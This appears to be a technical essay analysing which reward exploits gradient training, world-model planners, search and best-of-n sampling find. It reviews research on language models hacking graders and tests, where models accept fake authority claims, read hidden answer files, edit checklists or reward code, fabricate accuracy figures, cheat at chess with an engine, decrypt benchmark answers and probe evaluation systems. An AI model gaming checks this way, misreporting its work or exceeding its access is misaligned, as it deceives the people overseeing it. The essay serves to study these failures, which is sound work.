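$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,F(\theta+\delta)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[\delta]\,F(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big]\,\nabla F(\theta) = \sigma^2\,\nabla F(\theta)$$

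The first term vanishes because the changes average to zero, so favouring the better copies moves the parameters along the gradient. *Genes did misalignment first* notes that Oly Sourbut has set out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent.

The equivalence holds only when the changes are small. In the two-basin example, selection would keep a copy that jumped by chance from the trap to the lower minimum, which gradient descent never finds. The difference raised in the objection is therefore real. A gradient makes it possible to compare all the small steps without trying any of them, while a population has to try each variant but can include distant ones.

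Reinforcement learning looks more like selection in the objector's sense, because it favours the successful programs in each batch. But a single set of parameters carries over from one step to the next, and the programs are only evidence about in which direction to change them.

### Gradients through a learned world model

Dreamer is a family of systems that learn a world model and then train a policy on action sequences simulated inside it. In the first version, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, describe, the backward pass runs through the world model itself. Suppose the policy, with parameters θ, chooses action a, the world model F predicts the next state s′, and V estimates the value of that state. For this one step, the slope is

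$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial s'}\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor predicts how the next state would change if the action changed slightly. REINFORCE uses only the score and has no such factor. The factor makes it possible to learn which way to adjust an action even from a single simulated attempt.

Dreamer's use of gradients works naturally for actions that can vary by small amounts, like the force on a robot's joint. For discrete choices, it needs an approximate gradient. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after five million steps. PlaNet, an earlier system that used a learned world model to plan each action, reached 332.

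The third version of Dreamer (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*) instead uses the REINFORCE estimator on simulated sequences of 16 steps, with a critic to estimate later rewards. When it acts, it samples from its policy "without lookahead". It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Because the simulated actions come from the policy, an exploit with a propensity of 0.0001 is as rare in simulation as in reality. But simulated attempts take little compute, and a million of them would contain about 100 examples of the exploit. Training would then favour the exploit if the world model predicted that it would be rewarded.

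The world model can also be wrong. The first and third versions keep acting in the real environment and learning from what happens, which can expose predictions that were too optimistic. The fourth version, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned only from recorded play to collect diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Because there were no real attempts to correct the policy, the researchers kept it close to the recorded play by penalising differences between its action probabilities and those of a frozen copy that had learned by imitation.

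### A planner that uses gradients

GRASP, which Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, introduce, leaves the parameters fixed and uses gradient descent to improve a plan. It adjusts a sequence of actions a and also the simulated states s that the actions are supposed to lead through. The basic loss is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\|F(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

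with the first state fixed at the present situation and the last at the goal. The loss is zero when, according to the world model F, each action leads to the next state in the list. The computer can check all the steps in parallel, because the states are already written down.

Because the states could be adjusted, gradient descent could exploit the world model by finding a tiny change to a state far from the goal that made the model predict reaching the goal in one step. Psenka and colleagues therefore blocked the gradient through the world model's state inputs and kept the gradient through the actions. They also added random noise to the states to help the search escape poor solutions, and regularly refined the actions by simulating the whole plan in order.

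On PushT, the block-pushing task from the last section, GRASP solved 43.4% of problems that required planning 50 steps ahead. Plain gradient descent solved 37.6% and the cross-entropy method 30.2%. At 40 steps, the cross-entropy method solved slightly more than GRASP, 61.4% against 59.0%. Restoring the gradients through the input states lowered GRASP's result at 40 steps to 46.6%. All these figures measure success inside the learned world model, so a plan that worked only because of a prediction error would also count as a success.

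GRASP does not need a policy to propose plans, so how often an action was taken in the past does not directly limit its search. But like other gradient methods, it can get stuck, because a successful plan often has to move away from the goal before approaching it. The noise helps, but does not guarantee that GRASP will find such a plan.

### Search that trains the network guiding it

AlphaZero, from Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, has a network that gives each legal move a probability p and estimates who will win. Before each move in training, it runs 800 simulations using the exact rules of the game. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

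$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where Q is the average value found after move a so far, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The search thus favours moves that look good, that the network considers likely, or that it has rarely tried. Gradient descent then pulls the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the simulations, and its value estimates towards the results of the games.

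So the search provides a target for every move, much as a text provides the right next word. If π is a move's share of the simulations, the slope on its score is p − π. In the coding example, honest work earns 0.2 and tampering earns 1. Suppose a search of this kind had only those two options, with c = 1 and untried options valued at 0. If tampering's propensity p were 0.01, the search would first try it after about 580 simulations and then use the remaining 220 on it. Tampering's share would be about 27%, giving a slope of −0.26, a push about 33 times as strong as the policy gradient's 0.0079.

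If the propensity were 0.0001, however, the search would need about four million simulations to try tampering once. With 800 simulations, the target for tampering would be zero, and training would make tampering slightly rarer. AlphaZero reduces this problem by adding random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves.

The number of simulations also determines how far the search can move from the network's preferences. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the shares of simulations approximate the policy that maximises average Q minus a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities. The penalty's weight is

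$$\lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

where |A| is the number of possible moves. With two moves and c = 1, the weight falls from 0.26 after 10 simulations to 0.035 after 800. A longer search relies more on its own estimates and less on habit.

AlphaZero's search improves its policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). Silver and colleagues point out that averaging the evaluations of many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, while the searches in traditional chess programs pass the largest errors up to the final decision. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

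### Choosing the best of n answers

A simpler way to improve a model's output is to sample n answers, score them all, and return the highest-scoring one. This changes no parameters and uses no gradient. It resembles what Demski calls a filter, a selection process with only one round. When the answers are programs, the scorer can try each one by running it against tests, whereas a learned model of human preferences predicts how good the answers are.

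The chosen answer must be one of the n samples, so this method can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most n. With 16 samples, the probability of tampering can rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.0016. Even when tampering appears among the samples, the script may give an honest program the same score.

Repeating the process with training between rounds removes this limit. Suppose honest work always fails and, after each round, training makes the model produce each kind of answer exactly as often as it won. The probability of tampering would then rise from 0.0001 to 0.0016, then 0.025, then 0.34 over three rounds. Demski similarly argues that natural selection is much more powerful than a single filter because it repeats.

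### Three questions in place of two labels

The labels "gradient" and "planner" each combine three separate properties of a method: what it varies, how far it can move, and whether it tries the alternatives or predicts their results.

| Method | What it varies | How far | Tried or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on code | Parameters, using sampled programs | Small steps | Tried |
| First Dreamer | The policy's parameters | Small steps | Predicted by a learned model |
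| GRASP | Planned actions and simulated states | Many small steps, with noise | Predicted by a learned model |
| AlphaZero's search | Moves | Any legal move, but likely ones first | Predicted with exact rules and learned values |
| AlphaZero's training | Parameters | Small steps towards the search's choices | Uses the search's predictions |
| Best of n | Whole answers | Any answer among the n samples | Depends on the scorer |

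The weaknesses described so far depend more on how a method finds and evaluates alternatives than on whether it is called a gradient method or a planner. Rare exploits are hard to find for any method that draws its alternatives from the current policy, including best of n, which uses no gradient. Hills obstruct methods that move in small steps, including GRASP, which is a planner. Prediction errors can mislead any method that learns from a world model, including Dreamer, whose later versions do not plan when they act.

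A coding agent may reason about an edit, test it in a copy of the folder, and later learn from the rewards its attempts earned. The answers to these questions differ between these stages, and the agent may easily find an exploit at one stage that it would miss at another.

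## Which exploits gradient training finds

A policy gradient weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so training should reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces it and the grader rewards it. Measuring how often each happens before a run could make it possible to predict which exploits the run will find, and several groups tried this in 2026.

### Exposure

The grader is often another language model, which compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and decides whether they match. Such judges have odd blind spots. Some accept a lone "{" as the answer to a maths problem, or the words "Thought process:", or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of these patterns a policy would exploit first. They define the exposure of a pattern as

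$$E = N\,p\,a$$

where N is the number of answers sampled per training step, p is the policy's propensity to produce the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. E is the expected number of rewarded samples of that pattern per step at the start of training.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker showed which accepted answers were correct. Before each run, they recorded the exposure of 14 known patterns.

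Left alone, this policy produced only 19 answers out of 174,760 that matched a pattern, so the total exposure would be below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all 19. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these with examples of each pattern. They rotated the percentages across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern common in one version was rare in another.

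Across 36 main runs with seven judges, 12 runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest propensity in two. The 12 runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent, but six further runs, each with its own starting policy, gave the same result. In one of these, the policy produced a false claim of authority 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The policy produced a fake explanation only 0.6% of the time, but the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. The false claim had the higher exposure (3.33, compared with 1.35 for the fake explanation) and took off first.

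Exposure also predicted timing. For the 12 first takeoffs, Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve that amounts to

$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}}$$

so halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait. For the false claim, this gives step 82, with a predicted window from step 44 to step 153, and the takeoff came at step 60. This matches the simple softmax policy, where a rare exploit's probability grows in proportion to its own square and the wait is therefore proportional to one over its starting value.

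If the curve held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would take about 10,000 steps to appear. That is a long extrapolation, but it fits the three control runs without planted patterns, which showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Blocking an exploit delayed exploitation only slightly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, another pattern took off 10 and 20 steps later, respectively, than the original had.

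### Hard problems and later takeovers

Exploitation occurred only in runs on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. Runs on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight tries, produced none, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets a push of

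$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones. At those acceptance rates (q of 0.2 and 0.64), the push is about 1.9 and 0.7, so each successful exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. Training also reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, training reinforces it where the average is 20% and discourages it where the average is 64%. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

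The same arithmetic explains why the first exploit does not always last. In six runs another pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early on, the average acceptance rate is low, and the pattern with the most rewarded samples pulls ahead. Once it fills most of each group, the average rises to that pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain.

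Training can switch to a better exploit only if the policy still samples it. In one run, the false claim of authority took over at step 50. The fake explanation, a better exploit, followed at step 70 and had replaced the claim by the end. In a nearly identical run, the policy had already stopped producing the fake explanation, so the false claim stayed.

### Planting an exploit by accident

Lyu and colleagues raised the propensities on purpose, but ordinary training data can also raise them. Khalifa and colleagues first used reinforcement learning alone to train eight models on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can either solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the puzzle's files. Two models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

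They then fine-tuned those six before reinforcement learning, on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and filtered only for passing the tests. o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it could not find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats of this kind. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model of that size to stay honest, while two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

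To check that the cheats were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. The grader was equally easy to exploit in both runs, so the difference came from what the policy had learned to produce before the first reward.

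Fine-tuning may also have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini cheating and disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat from rewards alone and changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, although the two models also differ in size.

Cheating also spread beyond the training task, to ordinary programming problems with some tests visible and others hidden. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers or used similar shortcuts rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after all the training. Countdown-Code had rewarded tampering but not hard-coding, so an exploit can become common without being rewarded if training rewards a related one.

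### Exploits that go along with good answers

A grader may also give partial credit, so that an answer's reward depends on both its quality and any exploit it contains. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL to study this case. One judge scores each answer against written criteria. Another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. Because the two scores stay separate, Wang and colleagues can see when the policy starts earning the bonus at the expense of quality.

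They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with one bonus feature per run. Six of the eight combinations of task and feature ended in exploitation, at very different times. To explain the differences, they divided the odds of each feature appearing in good answers by its odds in poor answers, using the first 60 steps. This ratio is 1 if the feature is equally common in both and below 1 if it is more common in poor ones.

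| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy began exploiting features sooner when they tended to accompany good answers. We would expect this from the policy gradient, because it responds to the whole reward. For example, if answers that praise themselves score 0.3 lower on quality, a bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.2 ahead. But the evidence comes from one model with three runs per task, and the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature was at the start. Rarity may explain why the policy never exploited two combinations, blessings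 in the instruction task and the fixed layout in the medical task. Wang and colleagues also suspect this, and think the policy might have found them with longer training.

How easily the model could produce a feature seemed to affect how fast exploitation spread afterwards. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

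### Predicting a run before running it

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the starting rate of cheating does not predict how long a run can safely last, so exposure is not the only factor. They collected 325 runs on programming problems, with over 19 million sampled programs. Most runs used a loophole in which the grader accepts a test function that the model can write itself. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the programs cheat.

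Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings. Some policies that cheated more at the start reached onset later, and changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of samples moved the onset for the same starting policy. This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a single run, under the same settings.

Cheating started earlier with more samples per problem, since a rare cheat then has more chances to appear and earn a reward. Putting the easy problems first also tended to make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in the run, when correct programs are rare and compete little with cheats. That fits Lyu and colleagues' results on hard problems.

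They then built a simulator of the training process. For each problem it stores three probabilities, for a correct program, a cheat and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities and updates them with

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where S holds the probabilities, B is the batch of outcomes, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones, and both can carry the effect of cheating on one problem over to other problems. Deng and colleagues fitted α and β to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for eight training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model.

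The simulator's median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the same set-up to predict onset in five others gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between identical runs. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model used about 49, so the simulator saves compute after a few candidates.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems that it predicted would delay cheating. In real runs, cheating began on average 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before then.

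In this procedure the trainer plans by proposing several ways to run the training, predicting the result of each with a simulator, and carrying out the most promising one. Every update within the run still uses an ordinary policy gradient. So planning can reduce exploitation as well as cause it. But the simulator was trained on runs on the same pool of problems, in which the cheat was already known and detectable, so it could not predict an exploit that nobody had labelled.

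### Behaviour the starting model almost never produces

These experiments cover exploits that the starting policy produced at least occasionally. If reinforcement learning could only make a model's existing behaviour more common, sampling the starting model heavily enough would reveal every exploit that training could find. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also produce new behaviour, and most of the evidence comes from models solving problems legitimately rather than exploiting flaws in the task.

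The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models solve more problems when k is small, but that their starting models overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, while learning from a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

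The main counterexample was ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning, whose developers argued that it could expand what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL's models with their starting model on each question, with up to 16,384 tries. A later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. A model can solve or miss a borderline question by chance, but chance alone would not make losses more than three times as common as gains. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised success on a single try from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every question given 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at every number of tries tested, so ProRL did expand what the model could solve, but only on a narrow range of tasks.

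Work from 2026 supports both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small maths model solved only after training, and found the starting model could solve all of them within 64 tries. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the starting model failed every problem in the two hardest groups in 1,024 tries, but the trained model could solve them reliably within 16. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications for programs, found 33 problems that only the trained model solved within 256 tries and one that only its predecessor solved.

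Much of the disagreement is about how many samples without an exploit are enough to say that a model never produces it. Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 3,000 chance of appearing in any answer. It would be absent from 1,024 test samples about 71% of the time, but a training run of 786,000 programs would contain about 260 examples. The larger number of samples matters more for exploits than for honest solutions. A correct program solves only its own problem, while the same edit to the test script works on every problem, so rewards from the whole run can reinforce it.

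In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples a run needs. They trained tiny language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one, a key usually opens a chest, but if it fails, either the key has jammed or the lock has changed so that only a hammer works. When the rule is reliable, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. By controlling the games the models first learned from, the researchers could make the switch as rare as they liked.

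When the switch was rare, 138 of 210 runs learned it for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, computed from the starting model, predicted success. The chance of learning the switch was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was 35, and 90% when it was 80.

Counting groups also explains an apparent conflict between Deng and colleagues and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues over the number of samples per problem. Deng and colleagues added samples while keeping the number of problems per step fixed, so the total number of samples rose. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total fixed, so larger groups meant fewer of them. Since a second success in the same group adds little, this reduced learning: the model learned in one run of ten with groups of 256,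 compared with nine of ten with groups of 4 or 16.

At one level of rarity, none of their runs learned the switch, and training made the switch rarer still. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted. The behaviour was therefore learnable, but too rare for the shorter runs to learn. Learning could also spread to cases that training never sampled. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch on the other rules.

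For the coding model, if tampering has a propensity of 0.0001, a run with 64 groups of 16 programs at each of 768 steps would contain about 79 groups with at least one tampered test. By the toy puzzles' threshold, that would probably be enough for tampering to take off. But in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took off only after 234 to 804 rewarded answers had used it, so 79 might be too few.

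Some behaviours seem to stay out of reach of gradient training. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), for each of seven kinds of physics problem, none of roughly 8,500 samples earned a reward, so the policy gradient on those problems stayed at zero. A little outside help can change that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that guidance from a stronger model on a few selected problems produced the first successes, which reinforcement learning then built on. In the same way, a handful of cheating examples gives reinforcement learning an exploit to build on.

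### Training can make rare exploits rarer

Reinforcement learning also changes what the policy will sample later. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group of N answers contains both successes and failures, so that training updates the policy, but misses a particular rare kind of success. If μ is the chance that an answer earns a reward and τ is the chance that it is of the rare kind, the probability is

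$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

With μ = 0.2 and τ = 0.01, this is 30% for groups of 2, 75% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. In such updates, the common successes tend to gain probability while the rare one loses it. Plyusov and colleagues were concerned about unusual correct solutions, but the formula uses only the reward, so it applies equally to a rare exploit in a model that often succeeds honestly.

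Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, saw a similar narrowing in individual words. Where words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were already unlikely, standard GRPO made them even less likely, although they often open a new line of reasoning. They added a penalty that protects such words and kept training stable for about 3,000 steps. A method that preserves rare honest ideas would presumably preserve some rare exploits too, but neither group tested this.

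### Exploits nobody would have predicted

Trial and error, unlike prediction, can find an exploit without anyone understanding why it works. One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B, has explicit instructions to reject nonsensical answers, yet it accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the 471 problems. It accepted a fake system notice ordering it to approve the answer on only 0.6% of them. Qwen3.8-27B, a similarly named judge with the same instructions, never accepted the "{".

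Lyu and colleagues planted the "{" in their policies, so their runs show that training amplifies the exploit but don't show that training can discover it unaided. They do cite earlier work in which policies training against a flawed judge learned to submit similar strings instead of solving the problem.

Researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection met such surprises long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of their stories. In one, students evolved programs to play a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program won by playing very distant moves, because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the enlarged board and crashed. In another, a program had to produce output matching a file of correct answers. It deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison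 found no difference.

In a third story, evolution was meant to find a way to brake aircraft gently in a landing simulator. It instead produced a braking force so large that it overflowed the variable that stored it, so the simulator recorded a force of almost zero and gave the landing a perfect score.

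## Which exploits planning finds at run time

After training, a model can still find exploits by trial and error, as those evolved programs did, but it can carry lessons between attempts only in its context, the text it is working from. It can also use foresight, predicting that an exploit will work before trying it. A simpler explanation for an exploit may be that earlier training reinforced it as a habit, or that the model read about it in its pretraining text, on which it first learned to predict the next word.

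### Wordle with the answer in a file

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) took text games from an open-source collection and gave the model playing them a simulated folder containing exploits they had planted. Because they knew where each exploit was, a program could record when the model used one, so nobody had to judge its behaviour from the transcript.

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. Roth and colleagues put the secret word in a file. They also put a bug in the game's code, which the model could read. If a guess was too short, the game filled in the missing letters from the secret word. The prompt told the model to win and mentioned the folder, but neither forbade nor suggested opening other files. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's private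 instructions or edit a file whose contents the game inserted into the opponent's input.

Most models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had two guesses at Wordle instead of six. We would expect this from a planner, because honest play becomes less likely to win while reading the answer file works just as well.

To study memory, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with all the earlier games in context. The only exploit available was the answer file. Each model did this 20 times. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games, winning some and losing some, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again.

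The repetition is good evidence of learning within the context. The parameters never changed, so if every game had started with an empty context, the chance of opening the file would have been the same each time. The memory must have made the difference, since it now recorded where the file was and that it had helped. In one run, Gemini noted that a decrypted file had worked in the previous game and set out to check whether the same approach would work again.

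The delay before the first use is weaker evidence. Suppose a model learned nothing and had a 10% chance of opening the file in each game. It would open the file at least once by the fifth game in 41% of runs and by the tenth in 65%. A gradual rise in the number of runs with cheating could therefore come from chance alone. To show that losing prompted the search, we would need to find that models yet to cheat were more likely to start after a loss.

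Hiding the answer more carefully reduced cheating. Roth and colleagues tried six levels of concealment, from telling the model where the answer file was to encrypting it in a crowded folder with the key stored elsewhere. Qwen and Kimi cheated every time when the prompt gave the location, and never when they had to look for it. These models used the exploit when told where it was but did not find it themselves, much as the robot planner failed because it never proposed the right plan.

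### Reflection and foresight

Reflection can make a model try something it would almost never do on a first attempt. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a checklist of research tasks that had not been completed. The models could score well only by editing the checklist to make the work look finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed the model its low reward, asked it to reflect on how to improve, and let it try again in the same context, it edited the checklist in 2% of 512 runs. More capable models found the exploit after fewer rounds and more often, in up to 97% of runs.

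Extra attempts alone would not explain the result for GPT-4o mini. If an action never happens in 10,000 attempts, its chance per attempt is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would succeed in at most about 0.3% of runs. Reflection changed what the model was likely to do next. A low rate measured on fresh prompts can therefore badly underestimate how often a model will use an exploit after a few failures.

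Reflection alone never led the models to edit the code that computed their reward, the most extreme exploit in the set. But when McKee-Reid and colleagues used reflection to find successful attempts at the easier tasks and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on them, the model occasionally edited that code in two of three runs. An exploit that a model finds while acting can therefore affect later training.

These models reflected after receiving a low score, so they were learning from trial as well as planning. Roth and colleagues' records contain clearer cases of foresight. In one, a model with two guesses at Wordle read the game's code before guessing, noticed the bug, and worked out that a one-letter guess would reveal the other four letters. It then came across the answer file and used that instead, so it never tested its prediction. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned about a bug in a sliding-tile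 puzzle by using it. One of its moves swapped two numbered tiles, which the rules forbid. When the game accepted the move, the model planned to solve the rest of the puzzle with swaps.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes another case that looks like foresight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file, which passed the automated checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero found this exploit without a failed submission because reading the script was enough to predict what would pass.

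### Cheating at chess

Chess was an early test of whether language models would cheat while acting. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish gave agents access to a chess game's code and used another language model to judge whether they cheated. Thaman notes that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were among the reasoning models caught gaming the task. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

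The software around the agent also encouraged planning. According to *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, the software took the model through a repeated cycle of updating its memory, revising a high-level plan, choosing a subgoal and issuing commands. That later paper replaced the cycle with a plain command line, so that any planning would have to come from the model.

In a 2026 chess test by Dean Valentine, the agent plays Stockfish, a chess program that no language model can beat unaided, but isn't told who its opponent is. The agent's computer is also connected to a chess engine, and asking that engine for moves counts as cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 games per condition, then changed one sentence of the prompt. The original sentence described the test as measuring the ability to beat the best current chess algorithms, and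 the new one described it as measuring chess ability "with other players".

| Model | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

The engine was equally easy to reach under both prompts, so the difference came from how the models responded to the wording. A planner might cheat less under the new prompt because it expects a better chance of winning honestly against ordinary players. Phan and colleagues emphasise another reason, which is that an agent asked to do the impossible is left unsure what its user wants. A habit of using outside help when a task sounds impossible would produce the same results.

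Phan and colleagues also separate finding a way to cheat from using it. Their tests plant clues, such as a log that gives the location of a colleague's work, and reading a clue does not by itself count as cheating. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acted on a smaller share of those they found. A low cheating rate can therefore mean that a model never found the exploit, and a more capable successor might find it.

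### Working out what the test is

Some models have worked out which test they were taking. BrowseComp tests models on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* (2026) describes how the model began with ordinary searches, became suspicious of the question's unusual structure, and identified the test by going through the benchmarks it knew. It then found the encrypted answers and the password in public code and wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool could not read the answer file, it found another copy.

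Pretraining knowledge clearly helped, since the model could hardly have identified a benchmark it hadn't encountered in training. But the sequence is hard to explain as a memorized procedure or a fixed habit, because the model also had to work around a file format its tool couldn't handle.

Cases like this had little effect on the model's overall score. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 unintended solutions of various kinds in a multi-agent version of the test. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

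The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what they could attack. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). Some searched the internet for solutions, and some probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the answer. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but it did no damage. Probing the software suggests that a model had at least guessed that the answer was available nearby, though it need not have understood how the scoring worked.

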